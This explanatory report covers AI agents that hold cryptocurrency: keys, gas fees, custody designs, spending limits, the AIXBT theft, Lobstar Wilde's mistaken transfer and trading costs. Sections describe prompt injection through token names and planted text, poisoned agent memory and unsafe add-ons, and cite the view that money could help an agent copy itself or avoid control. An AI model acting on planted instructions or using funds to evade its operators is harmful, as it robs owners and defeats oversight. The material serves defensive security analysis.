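# AI agents that hold and spend cryptocurrency: ways of earning money and their limits

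## What it means for an AI agent to hold cryptocurrency

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. If one of those tools is a cryptocurrency wallet, the agent can receive, hold and send money without a person approving each payment. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes a rapid rise in the number of such agents. Operators have used them to trade tokens, manage pools of assets and bet on prediction markets, among other things. Whether an agent can earn more in these ways than it costs to run depends partly on how the underlying payment system works.

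### Ledgers, keys and contracts

A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and payments. Many computers, called nodes, each keep a full copy and follow shared rules for agreeing on new entries, so no bank or other company has to run the ledger. Ethereum, whose currency is ether (ETH), is a useful example because much of the software for agents runs on it or on cheaper networks built on top of it.

An ordinary Ethereum account begins with a private key, a secret number of 64 hexadecimal characters that software picks at random. The software derives a public key from the private key, and an address from the public key. Others can send money to the address, but nobody can work backwards from it to the private key. Opening an account costs nothing and requires no name or permission, so a program can do it as easily as a person. The developer guide *Ethereum accounts* states, "You never really hold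 cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". The funds are entries on the ledger, and anyone who has the key can sign a transaction that transfers them. A wallet is the software that holds or controls the key. An agent therefore holds cryptocurrency if it can get signatures from a wallet, and in many wallet designs the model never receives the key.

Ethereum also has accounts that are controlled by a program, called a smart contract, instead of a private key. A smart contract can hold funds and pay them out by its own rules. The guide *Introduction to smart contracts* repeats the computer scientist Nick Szabo's comparison to a vending machine, which dispenses a snack in return for the right money and selection, without a vendor present. Anyone can put a contract on the ledger, and other people's programs can call it. There are exchanges, lenders and betting markets built this way, and their code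 generally doesn't distinguish between an account controlled by a person and one controlled by an agent. However, a contract can't look up facts outside the blockchain, so it depends on services called oracles to supply them.

Ether's price moves a good deal, which makes it awkward for paying bills. Stablecoins are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, describes it as fully reserved and always exchangeable one to one for dollars. The total supply of stablecoins stood just below $280 billion in November 2026, after the steepest 30-day fall in more than four years, according to The Block's *Stablecoin supply drops $14.2 billion in largest contraction since 2022 bear market* (2026). Tether's USDT made up about 62.8% of the supply and USDC 25.1%. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the university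 blockchain research consortium IC3, notes that payment systems for agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins. It adds that Circle and Tether can freeze tokens, and do so when sanctions require it. An agent that keeps its savings in USDC therefore depends on Circle in a way that an agent holding ether does not depend on any one company.

The network charges a fee for every transaction. Gas is the unit of computing work, and the fee is

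gas used × (base fee + tip).

The gas fee for a transaction consists of a base fee, which the protocol sets, and a tip, which goes to whoever adds the transaction to the ledger. The sender pays in ether, even if the transaction runs and fails, according to *Gas and fees*. An agent with a thousand dollars in USDC and no ether may therefore be unable to move any of it, unless its wallet lets someone else pay the gas.

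Ethereum transaction fees are currently small. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026) uses the April average of 0.5 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and an ether price of about $2,350. At those prices, a plain transfer of ether, which uses 21,000 units, costs about 2.5 cents, a token transfer costs 7.6 cents, and swapping one token for another costs 21 cents. Fees can be much higher. A worked example in the guide *Transactions* assumes 200 gwei, at which the same plain transfer costs 0.0042 ETH, or nearly $10 at the same ether price. When blocks are full, the base fee can rise by 12.5% per block, enough to double in six blocks, or a little over a minute. Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, should lower fees generally but will sharply raise the gas charge for adding new data to the ledger. In late November it still had no launch date on the main network, according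 to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

### One payment, from decision to settlement

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier $20 in USDC for some data. The language model at its centre produces only text. The program around it sends the model its instructions, the latest events and a list of tools. The model returns text that names a tool and its inputs, which in this case amounts to an order to send 20 USDC to a particular address. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the next message and calls the model again.

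The wallet software turns that order into a transaction. The "to" field holds the address of the USDC contract, not the supplier's, because the contract keeps its own list of who owns how many tokens. The data field holds a four-byte code that selects the contract's transfer function, followed by the supplier's address and the amount. USDC counts in millionths of a dollar, so $20 is written as 20,000,000. The software also adds a gas limit, a maximum gas price, and a sequence number called the nonce, which prevents anyone from executing the same transaction twice.

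Next, the wallet signs the transaction by computing a signature from its contents and the private key. Any node can check the signature without knowing the key. If someone altered the amount or the recipient afterward, the signature would no longer match.

The wallet then sends the signed transaction to a node, which broadcasts it to other nodes, and the transaction joins a pool of pending transactions. While it is pending, the sender has a slim chance of stopping the payment by submitting another transaction with the same nonce and a higher fee, because the network executes only one transaction per nonce.

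Validators, who deposit ether as security for good behaviour, take turns adding a block every 12 seconds. Once one of them includes the agent's transaction, the USDC contract runs and moves 20 tokens from the agent's entry to the supplier's. The payment is still provisional at this point, because network trouble can cause the validators to drop the latest few blocks and rebuild them, though the transactions in them usually go back into the pool and reappear in a later block. Ben Edgington, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, explains that full settlement, or finality, takes two rounds of voting, in which validators representing two-thirds of the deposited ether must agree. Each round lasts 32 block intervals, and a transaction waits 16 minutes on average for finality. Many recipients do not wait that long. Exchanges, for example, usually credit a deposit after fewer blocks and accept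 the remaining risk.

After finality, the payment cannot be reversed unless the whole community agrees to rewrite the ledger. Attackers who finalised a conflicting history would lose at least a third of all deposited ether. Edgington puts that at almost 13 million ETH, around $30 billion at the April 2026 price.

For everyday mistakes, the more important reason is that no one can reverse an individual payment on a blockchain. A bank can often reverse a transfer to the wrong recipient, as Marino and Juels point out, because it controls the records. Circle tells its customers that a USDC transfer to a third party's address is irreversible. The supplier may choose to send the money back in a new transaction. Circle may freeze the tokens at their current address, which would stop a thief from spending them, but the agent's operator can only ask Circle to do so.

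Nodes check that the signature is valid and that the account can cover the payment, but they cannot check whether the payment is sensible. Marino and Juels describe how Lobstar Wilde, an agent built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, tried to tip someone $100 in the currency of another blockchain, Solana, but sent tokens worth $450,000. An ordinary model error is therefore more serious when an agent has a wallet, because the agent can spend the money rather than just waste a little of someone's time with a wrong draft.

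### Three meanings of autonomy

Firms that offer wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and so survive on its own. Allen and colleagues call this a misconception because it conflates several largely unrelated abilities.

In AI research, an autonomous system acts on its own perception and learning instead of following rules fixed in advance. Allen and colleagues call this intelligence autonomy and think current agents already have a substantial amount of it. Blockchain developers use "autonomous" to describe a program that resists tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is called execution autonomy. The vending-machine contract has execution autonomy but no intelligence. Paying without a person's approval, as a standing order at a bank does, is a third property, which the survey calls automation.

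A wallet gives an agent only the automation. Its judgement is exactly as good or bad as before. Its operator can still switch off the server it runs on or close its account with the model provider, however much ether the wallet contains. (Some developers are trying to build agents that nobody could shut down, but that takes a good deal more than a wallet.)

Automated payment does not require a blockchain. Programs have long had access to conventional financial systems, and card networks and payment companies have built products that let agents buy things. A blockchain does let anyone open an account without identification, whereas banks must establish who their customers are through know-your-customer checks. The network also processes an agent's payment on the same terms as a person's, which makes the payment hard to block. These differences matter in practice for software that has no identity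 papers, though they fall well short of making it independent.

Marino and Juels attach more importance to the wallet. They argue that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, because money can buy computing power and hired help, which could help a program copy itself or avoid control. The two positions are closer than they look, because Marino and Juels also treat the wallet as a means to other capabilities, and the agent would still have to earn the money, find somewhere to run and keep paying for it. How easily it could earn the money is an empirical question that matters to both positions.

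### Bots, assistants and agents

Programs traded on financial markets long before language models existed, so it helps to be clear about what is new. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security research, define an autonomous financial agent by four features. One or more language models power it, and it

- keeps assets or means of payment from one task to the next
- plans and executes transactions independently
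- needs no human approval for each transaction
- deals with outside systems such as blockchains, exchanges and other agents.

A conventional trading bot does not meet this definition because it follows fixed rules, such as buying whenever the price on one exchange falls 1% below the price on another. It acts very quickly and cheaply, but it keeps following a rule after the reason for it has disappeared. An agent can read a news report or the documentation of an unfamiliar contract and change its plan, but it is slower, more expensive and less predictable. The definition also excludes an assistant that prepares a trade and waits for its user to approve it, and a chatbot that gives financial advice but cannot act on it.

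These boundaries are less firm in practice. Mao and colleagues themselves describe a scale of four levels. At the first, a person takes every action. At the second, the agent may carry out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, while people decide on exceptions. At the third, the agent has broad discretion within a written policy, subject to periodic human review. At the fourth, people give the agent only goals and constraints. The same software can move up or down this scale when its operator changes a setting. An agent can also write a fixed-rule program to do the trading, in which case the language model picks the strategy and then costs nothing to run until the next revision. Reports of "AI trading profits" often omit which of these arrangements produced them, which makes it hard to know how much the model contributed.

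### The budget

An agent's balance can rise while its owner loses money, because many of the costs fall outside the wallet. A fuller account, over any period, is:

net income = receipts − model costs − gas − venue fees − losses − cost of converting to ordinary money

Receipts are everything the agent takes in, including trading gains and customers' payments. Model costs are the charges for running the language model, which accrue each time the surrounding program calls it, even when the model examines a market and makes no trade. Venue fees go to the exchange or marketplace. Losses include bad trades, mistaken payments and theft.

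Converting cryptocurrency to ordinary money matters because rent and most other bills are still paid in ordinary money. Circle redeems USDC for dollars directly only for customers with a Circle Mint account in good standing. Other holders generally have to sell through an exchange or similar business, which will usually charge a fee and check the seller's identity. An agent whose suppliers accept stablecoins can put off some of this cost, though its owner will probably want dollars eventually.

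If an agent holds ether and the price doubles, the ether is worth twice as much even if the agent is switched off, so this gain should be counted separately from what the agent earns. A fair test of a trading agent compares its returns with those from holding the same assets.

An agent that costs $5 a day to run must earn $1,825 a year to break even, before any other costs. With a daily cost of *c* and capital of *K*, it needs an annual return of 365*c*/*K*. Ten swaps a day at 21 cents each in gas would add about $767 a year.

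| Capital | Return needed to cover $5 a day | Return needed with ten swaps a day as well |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 182.5% | 259% |
| $10,000 | 18.25% | 25.9% |
| $100,000 | about 1.8% | 2.6% |

With $1,000, the agent must nearly triple its money every year to cover its costs, while the same agent making the same decisions with $100,000 needs to earn only about 1.8%. If it could reliably earn 5% a year, it would need $36,500 to break even. Small experiments can therefore lose money even when the strategy is sound. Large ones can make money even when the model contributes very little, since an owner with $100,000 could have earned something on it without an agent.

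A larger fund spreads the model bill and the gas over more capital, but venue fees and slippage, the difference between the quoted price and the price a trade actually gets, normally grow with the amount traded. An agent that sells its work needs hardly any capital. It can cover the same $5 a day by finding a customer who will pay that much plus the cost of the sale.

An agent can try to earn money by trading tokens and futures, exploiting price gaps between markets, supplying funds to exchanges, lending, or betting on prediction markets. It can search smart contracts for bugs, then either use them to steal funds or lawfully report them for a reward. It can also sell services for cryptocurrency, ask for donations, or issue its own token.

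## Setting up the wallet and guarding it against error and theft

Whoever funds an agent's wallet has to decide where to keep the private key and what rules a payment must meet before it is signed. Good key storage stops a thief from copying the key and spending the money from another computer. But an agent that acts on a false message or a miscalculation requests the payment in the normal way, so only the rules can stop that payment.

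### Five ways to give an agent spending power

The simplest method is to give the agent's software the private key. MetaMask, best known for its Ethereum wallet for web browsers, offers this option in its Agent Wallet under the name "bring your own wallet". The operator supplies a seed phrase, a list of ordinary words from which software derives the key. MetaMask's *Architecture* tells operators to store the phrase in an environment variable, a setting that the wallet program reads when it starts, and never to type it into a command. They can also encrypt it with a password. Anyone who obtains the phrase can spend everything in every account derived from it, and no company can refuse the payment, so the owner can save the money only by moving it before the thief does.

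With an exchange account, by contrast, the exchange keeps the keys and owes the customer a balance, and the agent only has permission to give orders. Coinbase launched such a product, Coinbase for Agents, on 11 June 2026. Users link an existing Coinbase account, set spending limits and let an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT trade and pay from a separate account, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* (2026) also describes isolated subaccounts and spending limits.

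However, ValueTheMarkets' *Exploring Coinbase for Agents* lists spending limits and maximum trade sizes among the controls still to come, and reports that an agent could also work through the user's main account. The two news reports from launch day are probably more reliable, but the disagreement matters because an agent connected to the main account with no working limit can lose everything there, whereas one confined to a subaccount holding $500 can lose only that amount.

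A third design splits the key so that no machine ever has all of it. Cobo, a company that provides cryptocurrency custody, uses this method, called multi-party computation, in its Agentic Wallet. The agent's machine picks a random number *d*₁ and Cobo's server picks another, *d*₂. The private key is

*d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ (mod *n*),

where *n* is a very large number fixed by the blockchain's signature system. Neither side reveals its number and nobody ever adds them up. Since *d*₂ is random, a thief who copies *d*₁ has learned nothing useful about *d*. To make a payment, each machine computes a partial signature from its own share, and the software combines the two into one signature. As Cobo's *MPC model* explains, the network can't distinguish the result from a signature made with a whole key.

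Cobo can't spend the money alone, and neither can someone who steals the agent's share of the key. But an intruder who controls the agent's machine can request payments just as the agent does, and Cobo will co-sign any that satisfy the rules.

A new wallet may place no restrictions on the agent. An agent can create a Cobo wallet with one command, without signing up, and Cobo states that the agent then counts as the wallet's owner and has no restrictions. Restrictions begin when a person pairs the wallet with Cobo's phone app, which is optional. Pairing lets the person set limits and freeze the agent immediately. It also creates a second pair of key shares, one on the phone and one at Cobo, for the person's own payments. An unpaired wallet can therefore lose its whole balance even though its key is split.

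Some wallets keep the whole key in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor designed so that other software on the machine can't read what is inside. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, which are separate from its exchange accounts, and MetaMask's "server-wallet" option both work this way. The agent sends a request to the company's service, which checks it and has the hardware sign it. The language model never receives the key, so nobody can get the model to reveal it.

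*Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Coinbase's announcement of the product (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), lists spending caps for each session and each transaction, and automatic screening that blocks high-risk payments. It describes the wallets as "true self-custody" and also explains that the keys remain in Coinbase's infrastructure. The owner may well be the only person entitled to spend the money, but still depends on Coinbase's service to make a payment.

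A stricter version keeps the key in a device on the owner's desk. According to the infrastructure vendor BlockEden.xyz (2026), the payments company MoonPay and the device maker Ledger offer a setup in which the agent does the research and prepares each transaction, and a person confirms it on the device. A compromised agent therefore can't spend anything on its own.

The last design puts the rules on the blockchain. A smart-contract account can accept two keys. The owner's key gives full control, while the agent's session key works only until a set time, up to a set amount and for approved addresses. BlockEden.xyz compares the session key to the valet key of a car. If the agent tries to spend more than the set amount, the contract rejects the transaction, and no company has to be online to enforce the limit.

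Ordinary Ethereum accounts have been able to work this way since 2025, through a network change called EIP-7702. The owner signs an authorisation that attaches a contract's code to the account. The code stays attached until the owner signs another authorisation to replace or remove it, although BlockEden.xyz calls the arrangement temporary. The original private key still has full control of the account, so giving the agent a session key adds little protection if the original key is on the same machine.

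Some smart-contract wallets give the agent much more freedom. On the TON blockchain, the owner and the agent have separate keys, and the owner can cancel the agent's key at any time. Until then, the agent has complete control of whatever is in its wallet. The amount deposited is therefore the spending limit, and TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* advises owners to deposit only what they can afford to risk.

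| Design | Who can spend | Who can stop a payment | Most that a compromised agent can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw private key | Anyone with the key | Nobody, in practice | Everything the key controls |
| Exchange account | The agent, by giving orders to the exchange | The exchange, or the owner by disconnecting the agent | The balance within its reach, or less if a spending limit applies |
| Split key | The agent and the provider together | The provider by refusing to co-sign, or the owner by freezing the agent | What the rules allow, or the whole balance if there are none |
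| Secure hardware | The agent, through the provider's service | The provider, or the owner where a payment needs approval | What the rules allow |
| Smart-contract account with a session key | The agent within its limits, and the owner without limits | The contract, or the owner by cancelling the session key | What the session key allows before it expires |

### A spending policy and its largest loss

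Before taking on a task, an agent in Cobo's system proposes a "pact", which sets out what it intends to do, how, under which limits and when its authority ends. The owner approves, changes or rejects the pact in the phone app. A program called a policy engine then checks every transaction against the pact before Cobo co-signs it. The limits are fixed once the pact is active, so the agent can't raise them.

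Cobo's *Spend limits* describes three kinds of limit. A per-transaction cap blocks any payment above a certain size. A rolling limit restricts the total spent over the past hour, day, week or 30 days. A review threshold holds larger payments until the owner approves them. A payment has to satisfy every limit that applies.

Suppose an owner puts $10,000 in USDC into a paired wallet so that an agent can buy data from three suppliers, and sets these rules:

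- The agent can pay only the three suppliers' addresses.
- No payment can exceed $200.
- Payments above $100 need the owner's approval.
- The total over any 24 hours can't exceed $500.

An attacker who takes over the agent but controls none of the three addresses can't steal anything. If the attacker is a dishonest supplier or has stolen a supplier's key, they could take $500 in five payments of $100 without approval. The approval threshold doesn't reduce that total, but it forces the attacker to split the money into smaller payments.

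The loss can grow for as long as the owner fails to notice. An attacker could take $500 at once, another $500 just over 24 hours later, and so on. With a balance *B*, a daily limit *D* and *t* hours before the owner freezes the agent, the largest loss is approximately

min(*B*, *D* × (⌊*t*/24⌋ + 1)),

where ⌊*t*/24⌋ is the number of complete days. If the owner is away for a 60-hour weekend, the most the agent can lose is $1,500. Emptying the wallet would take 20 instalments, or a little over 19 days. If the owner adds a limit of $2,000 over any 30 days, the losses stop after the fourth instalment, about three days in.

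Cobo's spending limit covers the 24 hours up to each payment. If the limit reset at midnight instead, an attacker could take $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after.

The same spending limits can protect an owner less in another product. If the owner of the Cobo wallet approves every request, the agent still can't spend more than $500 a day, because approved payments must also pass the other limits. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* explains that a payment above its wallet's daily limit triggers a request for the owner's approval. An owner who approves requests without reading them therefore has no firm limit.

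MetaMask's limits also depend on a setting. In Guard Mode, the wallet enforces the daily limit and lists of approved networks, addresses and token recipients. In Beast Mode, it enforces none of these and requires approval only for transactions that look malicious or risky, according to MetaMask's *Trading modes*. An agent can't switch from Guard to Beast without the owner's approval. Neither mode applies to an operator who supplies a seed phrase, and MetaMask lists policy-based approval for those wallets as "coming soon".

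### Payments that a dollar limit can miss

A dollar limit works only if the software can determine a payment's value. Cobo's engine converts token amounts at current market prices. If no price is available for a token, it skips the dollar limit and lets the operation proceed. This should rarely happen with stablecoins, but it might with a new token. To cover such cases, an owner can set a second limit in units of the token, which needs no price.

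An agent can also sign away money without making an immediate payment. Many token contracts let an account holder authorise another address to withdraw tokens later, and a system called Permit2 lets holders do this by signing a message. MetaMask does not count such signatures towards its daily limit. If an agent with $10,000 signed an unlimited authorisation for a thief, the thief could withdraw all of it, whatever the limit was. Lists of approved addresses help if they cover authorisations as well as transfers. Circle's *Custom policies* describes such lists for its agent wallets.

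MetaMask's method, by contrast, overstates losses when an agent trades, because it adds up everything that leaves the account, including money exchanged for something of equal value. If an agent swaps $10 of USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for another stablecoin, the total rises by $20, although the owner may have lost only a few cents in fees. A trading agent may therefore need a daily limit several times the amount the owner is prepared to lose, which makes the limit less useful against theft.

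If approvals go through email, an agent that can read the owner's inbox may be able to approve its own requests. Circle emails a code to confirm policy changes, and MetaMask emails approval links to users who sign in through a browser. Sending approvals to a phone that the agent can't reach avoids this.

MetaMask also offers a subscription that guarantees transactions it has judged safe, up to $10,000 a month, though the subscription's terms determine which losses qualify. This could reduce a loss, but the wallet in the example above already holds $10,000, the most the guarantee covers in a month.

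### Planted instructions and false memories

Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads so that the agent follows an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and everything it reads as one sequence of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's website for web programmers, warns that even a trustworthy site can pass on an attack through its users' comments. Some models have extra protections, but the same guidance says that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, and that researchers have repeatedly carried out such attacks on agents that use state-of-the-art models.

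An agent with a wallet reads a lot of text that strangers can write. Cobo's *AI-specific risks* mentions token names, messages attached to digital collectibles, contract logs and hidden text on financial services' websites. Anyone can create a token and choose its name, so an attacker can put text in front of an agent very cheaply.

A low success rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If a single attempt has a probability *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts works is

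1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that resists 99% of attacks may be good enough for summarising web pages, but not for guarding a large balance that strangers can attack repeatedly.

The policy engine offers better protection because it checks the transaction's destination, function call and amount rather than the text. An attacker may trick the model into treating a new recipient as approved by the owner, but this doesn't change the engine's list. Cobo calls a short list of approved contracts the main defence against prompt injection, but acknowledges that an attack can still succeed if its target is already on the list. A list that includes a large public marketplace is much weaker than one with three suppliers, because anyone may be able to sell on the marketplace.

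Other safeguards check whether a transaction looks sensible. *SoK: Security and Privacy of AI Agents for Blockchain* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes how ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents, scores proposed transactions using a token's performance and market conditions, and blocks those that score too low. This could help an agent avoid a fraudulent token. It would probably not help if an attacker asked for ether or USDC, because neither would look suspicious.

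False memories can make an attack last longer. Many agents save notes between sessions because the model doesn't remember earlier conversations. If an attacker gets a false entry into those notes, such as a record that the owner trusts a certain address, the agent may treat it as a genuine record days later, even if the attacker's original message has been deleted. Spending rules stored outside the agent's memory still apply, but an attacker could also change an instruction saved in the same notes, such as "never send more than $100".

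In their survey, Mao and colleagues studied how a failure in one part of such a system can cause harm in another. They listed the parts, including the model's reasoning, its tools, the wallet and the settlement of payments. For each pair, they asked whether an attacker who compromised the first could harm the second without breaking its defences. Prompt injection against a wallet fits this pattern, since the wallet produces a valid signature for a false reason. They identified 12 such routes. Real incidents or working demonstrations support some of them, but the researchers mark three as more speculative because few studies have shown them directly.

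### Leaked secrets and unsafe add-ons

Agents often gain new abilities through add-ons, sometimes called skills, which combine written instructions with code. An add-on typically runs with the agent's own permissions. If a seed phrase is stored where the agent's programs can read it, a malicious add-on may be able to read it too and send it to a thief. Splitting the key or keeping it in secure hardware prevents this theft, but the add-on could still request payments, so the spending rules remain necessary.

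An add-on can also be unsafe without being malicious. On 21 March 2026, an automated scan by the software-security company Snyk rated an add-on for Cobo's own wallet as high risk. Snyk's *cobo-agentic-wallet-prod* (2026) reports that the add-on instructed the agent to ask for access tokens and invitation codes and to write them out in full in its commands. These secrets then pass through the language model and may end up in conversation logs, where other people or programs can find them. The scan also gave a medium-risk warning because the add-on read material from public sources, which could contain planted instructions. Snyk did not report that anyone had lost money.

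In the Cobo example, the wallet's key was already split, but an access token can let its holder give orders to a wallet service without having the private key. Operators who protect the key carefully but leave the token in a log may therefore still be exposed to theft.

### The AIXBT theft

AIXBT is an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on the social network X. On 18 March 2025, it sent about 55 ETH, worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), published the same day, gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. The agent's maintainer, who uses the name 0rxbt, said that someone had gained access to the dashboard used to run it, and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The article suggested that the attacker had used a series of social media posts to coax the agent into paying, but noted that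 no detailed technical account was available.

The maintainer's explanation is more likely. It came from the person with access to the system, and it fits the team's response. The team shut down the dashboard, changed servers and replaced the keys, which would have done little to stop a persuasive post. The article also mentions two "malicious replies" that prompted the payment, which may be where the idea that the agent was coaxed came from. The two accounts are consistent if the attacker broke into the dashboard and used it to insert those replies. In that case, the agent was following instructions from a trusted source.

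Training the model to be more suspicious would probably not have prevented the theft. A list of approved recipients might have, but only if the attacker couldn't edit the list from the same dashboard. The owner's dashboard needs at least as much protection as the agent, because someone using it can usually do more than the agent can.

AIXBT said that the emptied account was a "simulation wallet" used to build model portfolios and that its core systems were unaffected. Keeping that account separate seems to have limited the damage, but a wallet for simulations didn't need to hold $100,000 in real ether.

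### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer

The agent Lobstar Wilde gave away a fortune in tokens while trying to send a small tip, even though nobody had broken into it. Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, launched it on 20 February 2026 with $50,000 in Solana's currency, SOL, and the goal of turning this into $1 million. Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly sending small amounts to people who asked for help on X.

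A few days later, a user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, a little over $300, for treatment. The agent decided to help and sent its entire holding of more than 52 million LOBSTAR tokens.

SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* summarises the explanation Pash later published. An earlier session had crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash stopped the software from saving the agent's recent memory. After a restart, the agent still had its personality files and long-term notes, but had lost its memory of the large stock of LOBSTAR it already owned. To make the gift, it bought a small number of tokens and then checked its balance. It found 52 million tokens, treated them all as the ones it had just bought, and sent them.

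Other people suspected a unit error, since a misplaced decimal point can multiply a payment by a thousand or more. ChainCatcher reports that 4 SOL would have bought about 52,439 tokens and that the agent sent 52,439,283, almost exactly a thousand times as many. But 52,439,283 was also the agent's whole balance, and a decimal error would match that number only by a remarkable coincidence. It seems more likely that someone calculated the smaller figure from the larger one. Pash's explanation accounts for the exact amount without any coincidence.

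ChainCatcher also reports Pash's conclusion that this was not prompt injection. The stranger's story did persuade the agent to give something, but the agent normally gave small gifts, and this one was huge because it had lost its memory.

Reports of the transfer's value range from $250,000 to $450,000. The lower figure is correct for the moment of the transfer. The agent wrote soon afterwards that it had given away a quarter of a million dollars, and ForkLog gives the same value. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA envoie (in)volontairement plus de 440 000 dollars en cryptomonnaies* explains that the tokens were worth more than $440,000 only after the story spread and the price rose. SolanaFloor gives $441,000 as the value at the time, but that figure and Marino and Juels's $450,000 both appear to reflect the later price.

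The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, because there were too few buyers for such a large quantity and each sale pushed the price down. The agent's owner could hardly have sold them for $250,000 either. When a token is thinly traded, its quoted price multiplied by the number of tokens can be far more than anyone could sell them for.

A list of approved recipients would not have suited Lobstar Wilde, since its purpose was partly to give money to strangers. A better safeguard would have been a cap on each payment, preferably in tokens as well as dollars, because LOBSTAR was only days old and a price feed might not have covered it. With a cap of 100,000 tokens, the same mistake would have cost less than $500 at the token's price at the time. Pash could also have kept the gift money in a separate wallet and refilled it as needed, so that the agent would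 have lost only a small amount even if it misread its balance.

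## Trading tokens and futures

Trading is the most direct route for an agent told to turn $50,000 into $1 million, as Lobstar Wilde was. The agent buys a token it expects to rise, or takes a position that gains when a price falls. It makes money only if its forecasts are good enough to cover its costs, and the evidence from 2026 suggests they usually aren't. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed two fleets of agents for about six months and found no directional edge in either, meaning the agents couldn't predict price movements well enough to profit.

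### One trade, from data to exit

In October 2025, the AI company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade in a public contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* documents one trade by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from start to finish.

The models traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain. A perpetual future is a contract on an asset's price with no expiry date. A trader who goes long gains if the price rises, and one who goes short gains if it falls. The trader deposits only part of the position's value, and this deposit is called the margin. A $1,000 margin on a $10,000 position gives leverage of 10 times.

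Every two to three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model a prompt with recent prices, statistics calculated from them, and the state of its account, but no news. At 10:10 a.m. New York time on 19 October, bitcoin was at $107,982.50 and Claude's account was worth $10,258.87. Claude classified the price as breaking out of its recent range and ordered 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage. It set a stop-loss at $106,361 and a profit target at $111,000.

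Claude committed 40% of its available cash, about $3,323, as margin. At 20 times leverage, this gave it a bitcoin position of roughly $66,500, more than six times the value of the whole account. If the price had fallen 1.5%, to the stop-loss, the account would have lost about a tenth of its value.

The exchange filled the order at $108,026, slightly above the price in the prompt, which cost Claude about $27. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the software prompted Claude 443 times, and Claude held the position each time. The price then reached the target and the exchange sold automatically, for a gain of about $1,844. At Hyperliquid's base rate, fees would have reduced this gain by about $61. Claude would also have paid roughly $10 in funding, a regular payment between long and short traders that keeps the contract's price close to bitcoin's.

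The exit plan looks favourable, because the possible gain was almost twice the possible loss. But the target was also almost twice as far away. If bitcoin had wandered at random from $108,026, it would have reached the target before the stop-loss with probability

1,665 / (1,665 + 2,974) ≈ 36%,

where the two numbers are the distances in dollars to the stop-loss and the target. At 36%, the gains and losses cancel out on average and the trader loses the fees. Claude needed to be right about 38% of the time to cover its costs. Moving the exits changes how often a trade wins, but only a better-than-chance forecast can make it profitable on average.

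### Buying from a pool

Many tokens trade on decentralised exchanges, marketplaces run by smart contracts. A common design is a pool, a contract that holds two tokens and sets its price from the amount of each. In the simplest version, a trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged, apart from fees:

*x* · *y* = *k*.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ETH (*x*) and 200,000 USDC (*y*), so *k* is 20,000,000 and the quoted price is 200,000 / 100 = $2,000. An agent pays in 10,000 USDC, which raises *y* to 210,000. The pool must then keep 20,000,000 / 210,000 ≈ 95.24 ETH, so it pays out 4.76 ETH. The agent pays an average of $2,100 per ETH, 5% above the original quote, and the quoted price rises to $2,205 for the next buyer.

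For a purchase of Δ*y*, the average price is (*y* + Δ*y*) / *x*, so the slippage as a share of the quoted price is simply

Δ*y* / *y*.

Slippage in this pool is 0.05% for a $100 order and 50% for a $100,000 order. Some newer exchanges let a pool's suppliers concentrate their money around the current price, which reduces slippage on small orders but doesn't eliminate it on large ones.

If nobody else traded, the agent could sell the ether back and recover everything but the fees. In practice, other traders will quickly sell ether to the pool until its price matches the price in other markets again. If the agent then sells its 4.76 ETH, it gets about $9,091, a loss of $909 even though the market price of ether never changed.

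An agent can limit its losses by setting the smallest amount it will accept. If the pool can't deliver that much, the transaction fails and the agent loses only the gas fee. It can also check the size of the pool before deciding how much to buy. Checking matters most with new tokens, whose pools tend to be small. It also matters when selling, as the person who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens found.

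### Leverage, fees and liquidation

Exchanges charge fees on the full value of a position, but the trader pays them out of the much smaller margin. With leverage *L* and a fee *f* each way, opening and closing a position costs

2 × *f* × *L*

as a share of the margin. At 10 times leverage and a fee of 0.05%, every round trip costs 1%. An agent that made three round trips a day with a position of constant size would spend 90% of its original margin on fees in 30 days.

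Hyperliquid's base fee is 0.045% for an order that executes immediately and 0.015% for one that waits for another trader to accept it. At 10 times leverage, waiting reduces the cost of opening and closing a position from 0.9% of the margin to 0.3%, but the orders may never be filled. In Nof1's early tests, the models took many small gains that were worth less than the fees. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger trades with explicit exit plans.

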